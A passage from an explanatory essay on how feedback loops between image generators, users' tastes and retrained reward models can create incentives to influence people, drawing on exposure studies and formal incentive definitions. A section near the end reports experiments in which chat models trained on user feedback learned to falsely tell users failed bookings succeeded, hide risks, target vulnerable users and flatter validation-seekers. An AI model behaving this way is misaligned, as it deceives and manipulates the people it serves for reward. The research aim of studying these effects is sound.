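A user whose posters keep coming out with garbled lettering may stop asking for posters. If portraits come out well, the same user may ask for more of them. Fewer prompts then ask for posters, so the next reward model learns less about lettering and gives the next generator a weaker signal for improving it. This is covariate shift, because the mix of prompts changes while users' opinions of any particular poster stay the same.

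Staff picked the images in Midjourney's version 6 round, but the prompts were a random sample of those the community had written, so an image shown earlier could still have changed a later reward by influencing what people wrote.

Users may also learn which phrases improve their pictures. Suppose many of them start adding "cinematic lighting" to every prompt. Both images in each pair will then have cinematic lighting. The reward model can learn from these pairs which cinematic picture people prefer, but not whether they would have preferred a plain one.

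All this assumes that users notice what works and adapt, which they could do within a single session. This is an inference from how the apps operate, and no study found so far has measured it. The effect should also be easy to interrupt. For example, Midjourney devoted a version 8 round to prompts that ask for written text, so it collected judgments on lettering regardless of how many users had stopped asking for it.

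### What raters come to like

The remaining possibility is that seeing a generator's images changes what people like. This is concept shift in the strict sense, because the same person would then choose differently between the same two images.

To affect a later reward, the change in taste must also extend to new pictures, because the next round will mostly show new ones, and it must last until that round. In a shared reward model, users' changes will cancel out unless many of them go in roughly the same direction, though a personalization profile could still pick up each user's own change. How fast any of this would happen is unknown.

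A person who makes dozens of images a day and browses other users' work sees far more of a generator's style than a hired rater who doesn't use the app. The table lists the expected effect of common design choices on each route. These effects are inferred from the mechanisms described above, not measured.

| Design choice | Which images users compare | What raters like | Who rates | What users ask for |
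|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff pick images unlike the current model's | Weakens | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Users rate the images they have just made | Strengthens | Little effect | No effect | Strengthens |
| Raters come from outside the app | No effect | Weakens | Blocks | No effect |
| Staff write a fixed list of prompts | Weakens | No effect | No effect | Blocks |
| Only subscribers may rate | No effect | Strengthens | Strengthens | No effect |
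| A public gallery shows images with their prompts | Little effect | Strengthens | Unclear | Strengthens |
| Developers reuse one frozen dataset | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |

### Experiments on repeated exposure

People often come to like things more simply by encountering them repeatedly, which psychologists call the *mere exposure effect*. The best-known test with art is Cutting (2003), which used Impressionist paintings and pastels.

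James Cutting counted how often each picture appeared in books in Cornell University's libraries, as a rough guide to how often people might have seen it. He then showed 66 pairs of pictures to 166 students and asked which picture in each pair they preferred. They chose the more widely published one 59% of the time, although they said they recognised fewer than 3% of the images. Children aged 6 to 9, who had seen much less art, viewed a smaller set of pairs and chose the more widely published picture 51% of the time, no better than chance. If those pictures were simply better to look at, one might expect the children to prefer them too, although the children seemed to choose mostly by bright colours.

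In a later experiment, Cutting controlled the exposure. At the start of each of 21 lectures in a perception course, he showed 12 or 13 pictures for about two seconds each, without comment. Over the term, the less widely published picture of each pair appeared four times and the other appeared once. At the 22nd class, 116 students chose between the pictures in 51 pairs. They picked the more widely published one 48% of the time, while earlier students, who hadn't had the classroom showings, picked it 57% of the time for the same pairs. The gap between exposure and test ranged from 12 to 84 days.

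A total of eight seconds per picture, spread over weeks, was associated with a change of 9 percentage points, or about 0.36 in the average Bradley-Terry score gap. That change would be noticeable in a reward model, and the delay is similar to the time between some of Midjourney's releases.

However, Cutting's comparison group was a class from two years earlier, so he didn't assign students to the two conditions at random. A bigger problem for image apps is that he tested only the pictures he had shown, while an app's next rating round contains new images, perhaps in a familiar style. His closest evidence on this is that students claimed to recognise Degas's pictures of dancers about 9% of the time, well above the average. Cutting thinks they were remembering other Degas dancers, so familiarity may carry over within a style. But the pictures people said they recognised were not the ones they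 preferred, so we can't infer that liking carries over too.

A British experiment found that exposure can make people like pictures less. Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, describe showing students landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter, and Thomas Kinkade, whose paintings of glowing cottages sold widely but whom critics despised. According to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, more than 100 students took part. The experimental group saw some paintings once and others four or five times during classes, while a control group saw none of them. Both groups then rated every painting. The university reports that students who had seen more of Kinkade's paintings liked them less, while liking for Millais rose.

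Meskin and colleagues conclude that quality matters as well as familiarity, and that repeated viewing helps people notice it. That is plausible, but one painter of each kind is little evidence for a claim about good and bad art. Hyperallergic's *Bad Art Definitely Bad, Science Confirms* also points out that more of the participants had heard of Millais than of Kinkade. The researchers say they considered using Armen Eloyan's paintings as further examples of bad art in a follow-up, but dropped the idea because they came to like the paintings. If researchers exclude bad paintings that people come to like, the remaining ones are bound to support the theory.

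The Kinkade result suggests that image-app users who see the same glossy look every day might tire of it and vote it down. The next reward model would then steer the generator away from that look. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* summarises an older theory that familiarity is pleasant at first but too much of it becomes boring. Simple pictures may become boring sooner because viewers learn them faster. The paper also cites a meta-analysis that found the exposure effect somewhat weaker for paintings and drawings than for other stimuli.

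The effect of seeing an image may also depend on whether people rate it or just look at it. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* notes that ratings tend to fall when people judge the same pictures repeatedly, whereas liking tends to rise when they first see the pictures passively and judge them later. App users do both, scrolling past thousands of images and rating some of them.

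Repeated judging can also increase liking. In the experiments in *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, viewers without much art experience came to like difficult portraits more after evaluating them repeatedly, while familiarity alone did not have that effect. Together, these results don't reliably predict whether an app's users would come to like images more or less after repeated judging.

### Exposure to AI-generated images

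Alvero and colleagues also tested the effects of seeing AI-generated faces. They asked 570 US adults to assess applicants for a customer service job, based on profiles with written qualifications and a photograph. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see eight profiles with ordinary photographs, retouched versions of those photographs, or AI-generated faces that earlier raters had found very attractive. Every participant also saw the same twelve real candidates, mixed in with these eight profiles.

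People who saw the AI-generated faces rated the twelve real candidates 0.15 points lower on hireability and 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness. They would have interviewed 72.5% of the candidates, compared with 77.4% in the group that saw ordinary photographs. The retouched photographs had no such effect. But the retouching was mild, whereas the AI-generated faces averaged 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness and the ordinary ones 2.99. The experiment therefore can't show whether the effect came from the faces being AI-generated or only from their being so attractive.

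This is good evidence that generated images can change how people judge the next thing they see. It is weaker evidence about taste, because the participants judged job applicants in a single session and nobody tested whether the effect lasted until the next day.

Even if the effect did last, it might not reach a reward model trained on choices between pairs of images. Suppose seeing idealised faces lowers a user's opinion of all ordinary-looking faces by the same amount. Their choices between two ordinary faces would stay the same. Only choices between an ordinary and an idealised face would change, in favour of the idealised one. A reward model trained on ratings of single images, like the one Alibaba's team preferred for Qwen-Image-2.0, would learn the lower ratings directly.

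Labels can have their own effect. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that people judged art labelled as human-made to be more creative after they had seen art labelled as AI-made. Exposure raised people's opinion of the alternative in this study but lowered it in the hiring experiment. The two studies measured different things, and users of a generation app know that a machine made everything they rate.

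Liking a picture is closely tied to believing that a human made it, at least when the source is hidden. Chen (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people guessed which of 50 pictures humans had made and named a favourite. AI had generated 26 of the pictures, and the link between liking and belief held for all 50. If users learn to recognise a generator's style as artificial, they might start to like it less. That is speculation, because Chen took a single snapshot and can't say whether the belief affects the liking or the other way round.

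Studies that compare AI and human art at a single point in time disagree about which people prefer. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, participants who didn't know the source preferred the AI-generated picture of a pair significantly more often than chance. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) had 250 people rate pictures on a scale and 102 choose between paired pictures. The two methods gave conflicting results, and the choices favoured human art. We can't detect a trend in taste by comparing studies from different years, because their pictures and questions differ too much.

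No study found so far has measured whether users' taste changes as they use an image-generation app. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a psychology review, lists a related open question: whether people's idea of what AI images typically look like comes from seeing early ones, and whether seeing many newer ones would correct it.

Claims that users' preferences drift toward a model's outputs usually rest on research about text. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume such drift in a mathematical model. In support, they cite findings that AI assistance changes the tone, vocabulary and meaning of what people write, that biased writing assistants shift users' opinions on the topic they are writing about, and that AI help makes the content people create more alike. But a writing assistant can influence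 people by giving them arguments or suggesting words for them to accept, and a picture of a castle does neither. People's work can also become more alike because they accept the same suggestions, without any change in their taste.

### When answers change but taste does not

How the developer asks for a choice can also change which choice is recorded. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid to make a delivery. Participants learned how many points each event was worth, then compared short clips of the vehicle's path. They could sensibly judge a clip by the points the vehicle gained during it or by how good its moves were given the options it had. The researchers tried to push people toward one standard or the other without changing the points.

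Showing one of these two figures beside each clip worked for both standards, in groups of about 40 people, even though nobody told participants to use it. Training people in one of the standards also worked, in groups of 10, but only the training in counting points carried over to a new game with different rules.

Changing the question alone had a small effect. Compared with the neutral question of which path people preferred, asking which had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers significantly toward counting points, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" made no significant difference. Only 9 people answered each version. In a second game, which involved chance, neither new wording moved answers significantly toward its intended standard, and one moved them significantly toward a different standard.

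Midjourney's instructions have also differed between rounds, so the wording could explain part of any change in the votes. The experiment also suggests that what an app displays next to an image, such as a count of likes, could matter more than how it words the question.

Users who know what their votes are for may also vote differently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people changed their answers when they believed they were shaping a learning system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. A Midjourney member who is tired of glossy portraits might vote against one to change the next version, even if they find it the more attractive of the two images.

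Many recorded preferences aren't stable to begin with. In *Position* (not the paper on artistic style), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated nearly the same text twice. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot answers rated on a 100-point scale, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 such pairs. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

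PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is, showed more instability. The main figure of 36% inconsistent pairs is too high because some paired requests differed in meaning. For the three pairs with the same meaning, scores still differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time.

Averaging over many people wouldn't remove this problem, because the less consistent raters also gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people may well have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their data is about text and harm, and the rates for pictures could be quite different. But the little time users spent on each pair when unlocking Midjourney version 7 is a reason to suspect some instability there too.

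Random answers can look like a change in taste. Suppose users would choose one image over another 88% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2. If they grow bored and click at random on 30% of the pairs, the share falls to 77% and the gap to 1.2. The next reward model would then give the better image a smaller advantage, although users still like it just as much. A drop in the share of votes for a generator's style therefore isn't enough to show that people like the style less, because they may be clicking at random more often.

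## When influence on later rewards counts as an incentive

A generator can change what its users like even if nothing in its training favours such a change. If it makes glossy pictures because they score well, and users then come to like gloss, their new taste may be only a by-product. An incentive requires some link between influencing users and doing well in training. Researchers disagree about how strong that link has to be, so the same app can have an incentive under one definition but not under another.

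### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues define incentives in terms of performance, the accuracy or reward by which developers judge a learning system. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would raise performance. It is *revealed* to a learner that, with enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* from one that would not. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

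An app's generator might draw soft-focus portraits well and hands badly. If users who see many such portraits come to prefer them, showing more of them this month will raise the generator's scores after the next retraining. The generator then has an incentive to show more of them, provided that its performance includes next month's scores. This is also a *performative incentive*, an incentive to choose outputs for their effect on the data or tastes used to compute later rewards.

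Ordinary reinforcement learning against a frozen reward model hides this incentive, because next month's scores never enter an update. The developer could reveal it without changing the reward, for instance by releasing several versions of the generator to separate groups of users for three months and keeping the version with the highest ratings at the end. Krueger and colleagues revealed the incentive in simulations when they added an outer round of selection to a learner that had behaved as intended.

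If the winning version shows more soft-focus portraits because of their effect on users' tastes, it pursues the incentive. It might not do so, because the effect could be too small to distinguish from chance differences between the groups, or a version that draws better hands could gain more. A negative result is therefore hard to interpret. A generator that doesn't change its users' tastes may have had no incentive to change them, a hidden incentive, or an incentive it failed to learn.

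Krueger and colleagues also distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. A user might lose interest in soft focus after visiting a photography exhibition. A generator with no incentive to influence the user's taste would gain nothing by preventing that change, whereas one with an incentive to preserve it would earn more reward if the user's taste stayed the same.

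### A path from image to taste to reward

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give a stricter, causal definition in *Agent Incentives*. They draw a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. One node is the decision $D$, another is the utility $U$ that the system maximizes, and the rest are features of the situation.

Take some feature $X$, such as users' taste. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on $X$ if, for every optimal way of deciding, it matters to the utility how the decision affects $X$:

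$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\,\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\,\big]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy (a rule for choosing decisions), and $\mathrm{pa}^D$ is what the system observes before deciding. $U_{X_d}$ is the utility if $X$ took the value it would have under some decision $d$, while everything else followed from the decision actually made. Suppose an image app shows users vivid pictures, but their tastes develop as though they had seen muted ones. If this would change the expected reward, users' tastes are one of the means by which the generator gets that reward.

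Everitt and colleagues prove a simple test. A diagram allows such an incentive on $X$ if and only if arrows lead from the decision to $X$ and on from $X$ to the utility. During one ordinary training run, the diagram for an image app looks like this:

$$\text{image} \rightarrow \text{score from the frozen reward model}, \qquad \text{image} \rightarrow \text{users' later taste}$$

No arrow leads from later taste to the score, so there is no instrumental control incentive on taste. If the developer trained the generator on the sum of this month's and next month's scores, arrows would lead from taste to the next reward model and its scores, and the incentive would be possible. It still wouldn't exist if users' tastes didn't respond to images. The test can't measure how strong an incentive is.

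Everitt and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that chooses posts to get clicks. Posts affect users' opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the system may get more clicks by making users more emotional and thus easier to predict. They propose rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't affect the reward, because the reward no longer depends on actual clicks.

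A frozen image reward model works in much the same way. But Everitt and colleagues require the predictions to describe the original user, unaffected by earlier posts. App votes often fail this condition because the voters may have been looking at the generator's images for months. A reward model trained on those votes carries the influence of past images into the next run. The new generator still isn't rewarded for adding to that influence, but it scores higher for matching tastes that the previous generator helped form.

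### When the reward function itself can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, start from the person whose preferences may change. The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning has states, actions, rules for moving between states and one reward function. Theirs has a whole family of reward functions $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the person's *cognitive state*, meaning anything about them that affects how they judge an action. An action can change this state along with the outside world:

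$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, and $a_t$ is the system's action. The same action can be good under one $\theta$ and bad under another.

Carroll and colleagues use the term "cognitive state" because methods that learn rewards from people capture moods, mistaken beliefs and passing desires along with preferences. A bored user's random clicks could therefore count as a new reward function.

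To say that a system influenced someone, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline the *natural reward evolution*: the probabilities of each sequence of cognitive states when the system always does nothing. A policy influences the person's rewards if it changes those probabilities. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy does so:

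$$\mathbb{P}(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1} \mid \pi^*) \neq \mathbb{P}(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every optimal } \pi^*$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing and $H$ is the *horizon*, the number of steps that the objective counts.

This definition includes side effects. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. If random behaviour happens to change people's preferences, every optimal policy changes them. The system therefore has an incentive to change preferences under this definition, but not under Everitt and colleagues' definition, because its reward doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

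An image app can be in the same position. Suppose its frozen reward model gives vivid pictures a score of 2 and muted ones a score of 1, so the optimal generator makes only vivid pictures. Suppose also that 60% of users prefer vivid pictures after a month of seeing them, whereas 50% would have if the app had not existed. Every optimal policy changes users' tastes, so the app has an incentive for influence in the broad sense. But it has no instrumental control incentive on taste, because the generator would earn the same scores if its pictures did not change anyone's taste.

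The broad definition also depends on what counts as doing nothing. If the baseline is the previous generator, which also made vivid pictures, the new one may change nothing, in which case there is no incentive under this definition. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a baseline is hard in practice.

The broad definition is meant to include side effects, because unintended harm is still harm. That is a good reason to use it when deciding whether an app is safe to release. It is less useful for finding out whether training rewards a generator *for* influencing people, because it also counts cases where a style that scores well just happens to change tastes. To find that out, we need to know whether the effect on taste feeds into the reward and whether the learning procedure can detect it.

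### When influence starts to pay

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories, but seeing them makes him a believer. If the system then does nothing, he goes back to his original state. Bob's two reward functions are:

| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
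|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximizes the sum of Bob's rewards, judging each step by the state he is in at the time. Showing him conspiracy theories gives a reward of $-100$ at the first step and $100$ at each later step, while doing nothing gives $10$ at every step. Over $H$ steps, influence therefore gives a total of $100H - 200$ and inaction gives $10H$. Inaction gives the higher total over two steps (20 compared with 0), but influence gives the higher total over three steps (100 compared with 30) or more.

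Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible cognitive states and the system can move them from one to the other but not back. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than any available without it, influence is optimal under this objective once the horizon is long enough. Any reward lost at first only makes the required horizon longer.

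We can't tell from the numbers whether the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana, who doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her phone, but is glad of the nudges once she is energized. An image app that introduced people to an unfamiliar painter could fit the same mathematics.

Judging each step by the person's current state can favour influence that the person never wants. In another of their examples, a person like Bob initially gives inaction a score of 5 and influence 0, but once influenced gives them 25 and 20. The person prefers inaction in both states. Over three steps, inaction earns only 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns $0 + 20 + 25 = 45$. The gain comes from moving the person into a state where they score both options higher.

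For images, this gain depends on how the app collects feedback. If a user becomes easier to please and rates every picture higher, a reward model trained on single-image ratings would learn the higher scores, but one trained on pairwise votes would not.

### What a one-step objective leaves in place

Krueger and colleagues argue that a learner that maximises only its present reward has no incentive to shift its data, because a shift can only improve future performance. If so, training on one image at a time should be safe. Carroll and colleagues agree that a short horizon removes some incentives, but give clickbait as a counterexample. A misleading headline gets more clicks now but makes readers trust the site less later. Optimising only for the next click therefore favours the headline, while optimising over a longer period would account for the lost trust.

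The two positions are compatible because they define "incentive" differently. A system that shows clickbait is rewarded for the immediate click, and the loss of trust is a side effect that its one-step objective doesn't include. Clickbait therefore counts as an incentive for influence in Carroll and colleagues' sense, even though the system gains nothing from the loss of trust itself.

Carroll and colleagues identify three effects of lengthening the horizon. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, since a system can't learn a ten-step plan from three-step episodes. It also leaves more time for influence that lowers reward at first to make up the loss, as with Bob. And it can include later losses that a shorter horizon leaves out, as with clickbait. The first two effects create incentives for influence and the third removes them, so neither a short nor a long horizon is safe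 in general. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but the same change could let a recommender learn ways to make people addicted.

The same trade-off applies to an image that wins a quick comparison because it is eye-catching. In an invented example, a calm picture earns 5 from fresh viewers, while a garish one earns 8 but tires them so much that every later picture earns 3. With a horizon of one image, the garish picture is better, by 8 to 5. With a horizon of two, showing the garish picture first earns 11, while showing a calm one first and the garish one second earns 13. The best plan for two images therefore puts the garish picture last, because the lower rewards that follow it aren't counted.

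A frozen reward model doesn't account for the viewers' fatigue. It gives the garish picture 8 throughout the run, and the score can fall only after users have seen the new generator's pictures and voted again. A longer horizon might fix this sooner, but it would also let training favour a campaign to change users' tastes, even one that lowered rewards at first, if later rewards made up for the loss.

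People judge a picture after looking at it, so the picture itself can influence their judgement. Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard training on human feedback can be viewed as an objective that uses the person's *final* cognitive state. In Bob's example, this objective favours influence even with a horizon of one, because Bob values the conspiracy theories at 100 once he believes them, but values inaction at only 10 if he is left unchanged. With images, a bright face might draw a user's attention so quickly that they forget the prompt asked for a crowded street. A reward model trained on such votes would learn to reward bright faces, even if the user's taste returned to normal a minute later.

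A one-step system can also learn to optimize over a long horizon if its training labels measure long-term outcomes. Some recommenders choose the item with the highest predicted value of a long-term measure, such as the length of the user's whole session. The developer releases the recommender, records the sessions and retrains the predictor on them. In each round, the predictor estimates the long-term result of each possible choice, assuming the current policy makes the later choices, and the updated recommender picks the choice with the highest estimate. Carroll and colleagues show that this amounts to a standard reinforcement learning procedure, which reaches the long-horizon optimum if the estimates are accurate enough. They caution that accurate estimates are hard to get and that real recommenders are more complicated.

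An image developer could do the same by labelling each picture with the average rating its viewer gave *other* pictures over the following month. The reward model would still take only a prompt and an image, and the developer could still freeze it during training. But its score would include a prediction of how the picture affects later ratings, so the generator would be rewarded for delayed influence. The argument that per-image rewards rule this out therefore holds only if the labels record people's reactions to the image itself and nothing that happens later. Ordinary pairwise votes meet this condition, but a reward based on whether users renew their subscriptions would not.

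### Whose taste the objective serves

If people's tastes change, a developer who wants to give them what they like has to decide which tastes to use. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a problem with each.

| Objective | Taste that judges each action | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's taste at that moment | Can favour making the person easier to please |
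| Final reward | Their taste at the end, applied to every earlier action | Ignores what they wanted before the system influenced them |
| Initial reward | Their taste at the start | Can hold them to it, or make them unhappy later |
| Natural shifts reward | The tastes they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping them improve on those tastes |
| Constrained real-time reward | Their current taste, with a ban on changing how it evolves | May leave little to do except nothing |
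| Myopic reward | Their current taste, for the next action only | Misses delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | One taste that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which taste is correct |
| ParetoUD | All their possible tastes, each of which must rate the result no worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

A reward model that stays frozen for a long time resembles the initial-reward objective, since it keeps applying the tastes that people had when they voted. Carroll and colleagues show that this can create an incentive to influence people. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, the optimal policy is to keep showing them to him. If he loses interest, the optimal policy is to win him back, even though he no longer wants the system to do so. They call this *reward lock-in*.

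Retraining doesn't necessarily undo the influence on Bob. When the developer asks him again, he is still a believer and requests more of the same, so the new reward model accurately records a preference that the old system maintained. In an image app, people who have spent two years with glossy pictures may keep voting for glossy ones. New votes correct a reward model that has misread people's tastes, but they can't show what those people would have liked without the app.

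For image generators, this kind of lock-in would usually be drift rather than the result of an incentive. Bob's system plans over many steps, so it earns more reward by keeping him a believer. A generator trained on single images earns no extra reward for keeping a user's taste fixed, although showing the same style every day might still do so. That would happen only if familiarity made people like the style more, and the experiments with paintings gave mixed results on that.

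Serving someone's initial taste can also push them away from it. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant serves this ambition by encouraging him to write, but once he becomes a poet, he hates the life. If the assistant kept serving his original wish, it would keep him unhappy indefinitely. Similarly, a user who asks a personalized generator for neon cities might get so many that they can no longer stand them.

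### Experiments on language models

Language model developers have gone further in training on user feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how a team trained a reward model to predict whether live users would give a reply a "Love Reaction".

Across ten past updates of the language model, the predicted and actual rates of these reactions had a correlation of 0.95. The team chose the signal partly because it correlated with users staying longer. Although the predictions closely matched people's reactions, the team warned that a reward model trained on this signal mainly captures positive tone and needs separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

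In an earlier experiment, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when such feedback can be exploited. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from simulated users. In each round they collected feedback on the latest version and trained the next one on it, much as in a collect-and-retrain cycle. Conversations lasted only one or two turns.

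Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and gave better feedback. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation assumed that those who tried it would enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation higher, so the model learned to leave out the risks.

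These cases pass Everitt and colleagues' test because the model's message changes what the user believes or does, which changes the feedback. By contrast, when simulated users already wanted encouragement for a bad habit, the model could get a thumbs-up by giving it to them, without changing what they wanted.

Williams and colleagues also made only 2% of the users in a therapy setting exploitable. The model learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged harmful behaviour mainly when talking to them, while treating the others normally. Filtering out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but in the booking task it stopped the lies and led the model to talk users out of booking instead.

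In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what a model learns when it can't tell what each user wants. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these users from 0% to 50%, then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute, using the forum's verdicts as the standard.

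The original model sided with 34% of the posters whom the forum had judged at fault. That figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers, and stayed about the same when there were none. The model could still tell which posters were at fault as well as before, but it sided with both groups more readily. The increase averaged 11 points for at-fault posters who asked for honesty, only slightly less than the 13 points for those who made no request.

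When the model could read each user's goal during training, it mostly treated validation-seekers differently from other users. It sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and sided with other at-fault users less often than the original model did.

Image generators usually resemble the case with hidden goals, because a prompt such as "a castle at dusk" reveals little about the person who wrote it. If some raters strongly prefer vivid colours, we expect training to make pictures more vivid for everybody, including people who prefer muted colours. Personalization profiles could allow more targeted changes. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about paid annotators, who are harder to exploit individually because the model usually has no information about them.

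Other parts of these results don't apply to image generators. A chat model can lie about a booking that the user can't check, but someone viewing an image can see the whole product. A chat model can also say something in one turn that changes the user's feedback in the next, while an image generator's training episode ends when the picture is finished. The users in both experiments were also simulations that began each conversation afresh, with goals that earlier rounds of training could not alter. The models could therefore exploit what users wanted or believed within a conversation, but could not change the tastes of the users who would rate the next version.

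## Repeated retraining as performative prediction

When a developer trains a reward model on users' latest votes, the previous model has helped to produce those votes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, set out a general theory of such situations. They call a prediction *performative* if it changes the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank judges that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself wrong. A survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a clear road. Drivers then switch to that road and congest it.

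Neither paper deals with image generators. The applications to image apps below are extrapolations from the theory, not published findings.

### Two objectives

Write $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ for the data that appear after a developer releases a model with weights $\phi$. The average loss of some model $\theta$ on those data is

$$\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi)) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\phi)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

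where $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the loss on a single data point $z$. A developer could try to minimize either of two quantities:

$$\min_\theta \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi)) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_\theta \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta))$$

On the left, $\phi$ is the model already in use, and the data stay the same whichever $\theta$ the developer tries. On the right, each candidate $\theta$ is evaluated on the data that its release would produce. Perdomo and colleagues call this quantity the *performative risk*.

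Developers usually work with the left-hand objective, over and over. *Repeated risk minimization* means releasing a model, collecting the resulting data, fitting the next model to them, and starting again:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_\theta \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_k))$$

A model is *performatively stable* if this procedure returns it unchanged. A model that minimizes the right-hand objective is *performatively optimal*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never give the developer a reason to change it. Another model might do better on the data *it* would produce, but the developer can't see those data without releasing that model.

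They also split the performative risk into two parts:

$$\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) = \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))\big]$$

A developer can lower the first part by fitting current data well, which is called *learning*. The developer can lower the part in brackets by moving people toward behaviour on which the model has a smaller loss, which is called *steering*. For a reward model, steering could mean making users' votes more lopsided and so easier to predict.

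### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between stable and optimal models with a coin. Each coin carries a mark, $x = +1$ or $x = -1$, and its chance of landing heads is

$$P(\text{heads}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$$

Here $\mu$ is the coin's own bias and $\varepsilon\theta$ is the extra bias caused by the model's prediction. The model predicts that the probability of heads is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \theta x$. Its loss is the squared difference between this prediction and the result, where heads counts as 1 and tails as 0.

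If $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the best fit to the tosses made under model $\theta_k$ is $\theta_{k+1} = 0.2 + 0.2\,\theta_k$. Starting from $\theta = 0$, retraining gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches 0.25. At $\theta = 0.25$, the model predicts that 75% of coins marked $+1$ will land heads, and 75% of them do. In general, the stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$.

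To find the optimal model, we have to let the coin change along with $\theta$. The performative risk then works out as

$$\tfrac{1}{4} - 2\mu\theta + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\theta^2$$

which is lowest at $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or 0.333 with these numbers. This model predicts 83% heads, but only 77% of the tosses land heads. Its loss is nevertheless 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model, because the exaggerated prediction pushes the coin further from 50:50 and a lopsided coin is easier to predict.

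A developer who started with the optimal model and retrained on the resulting tosses would move away from the optimum. The next fit would be $0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.333 = 0.267$, and further rounds would approach 0.25.

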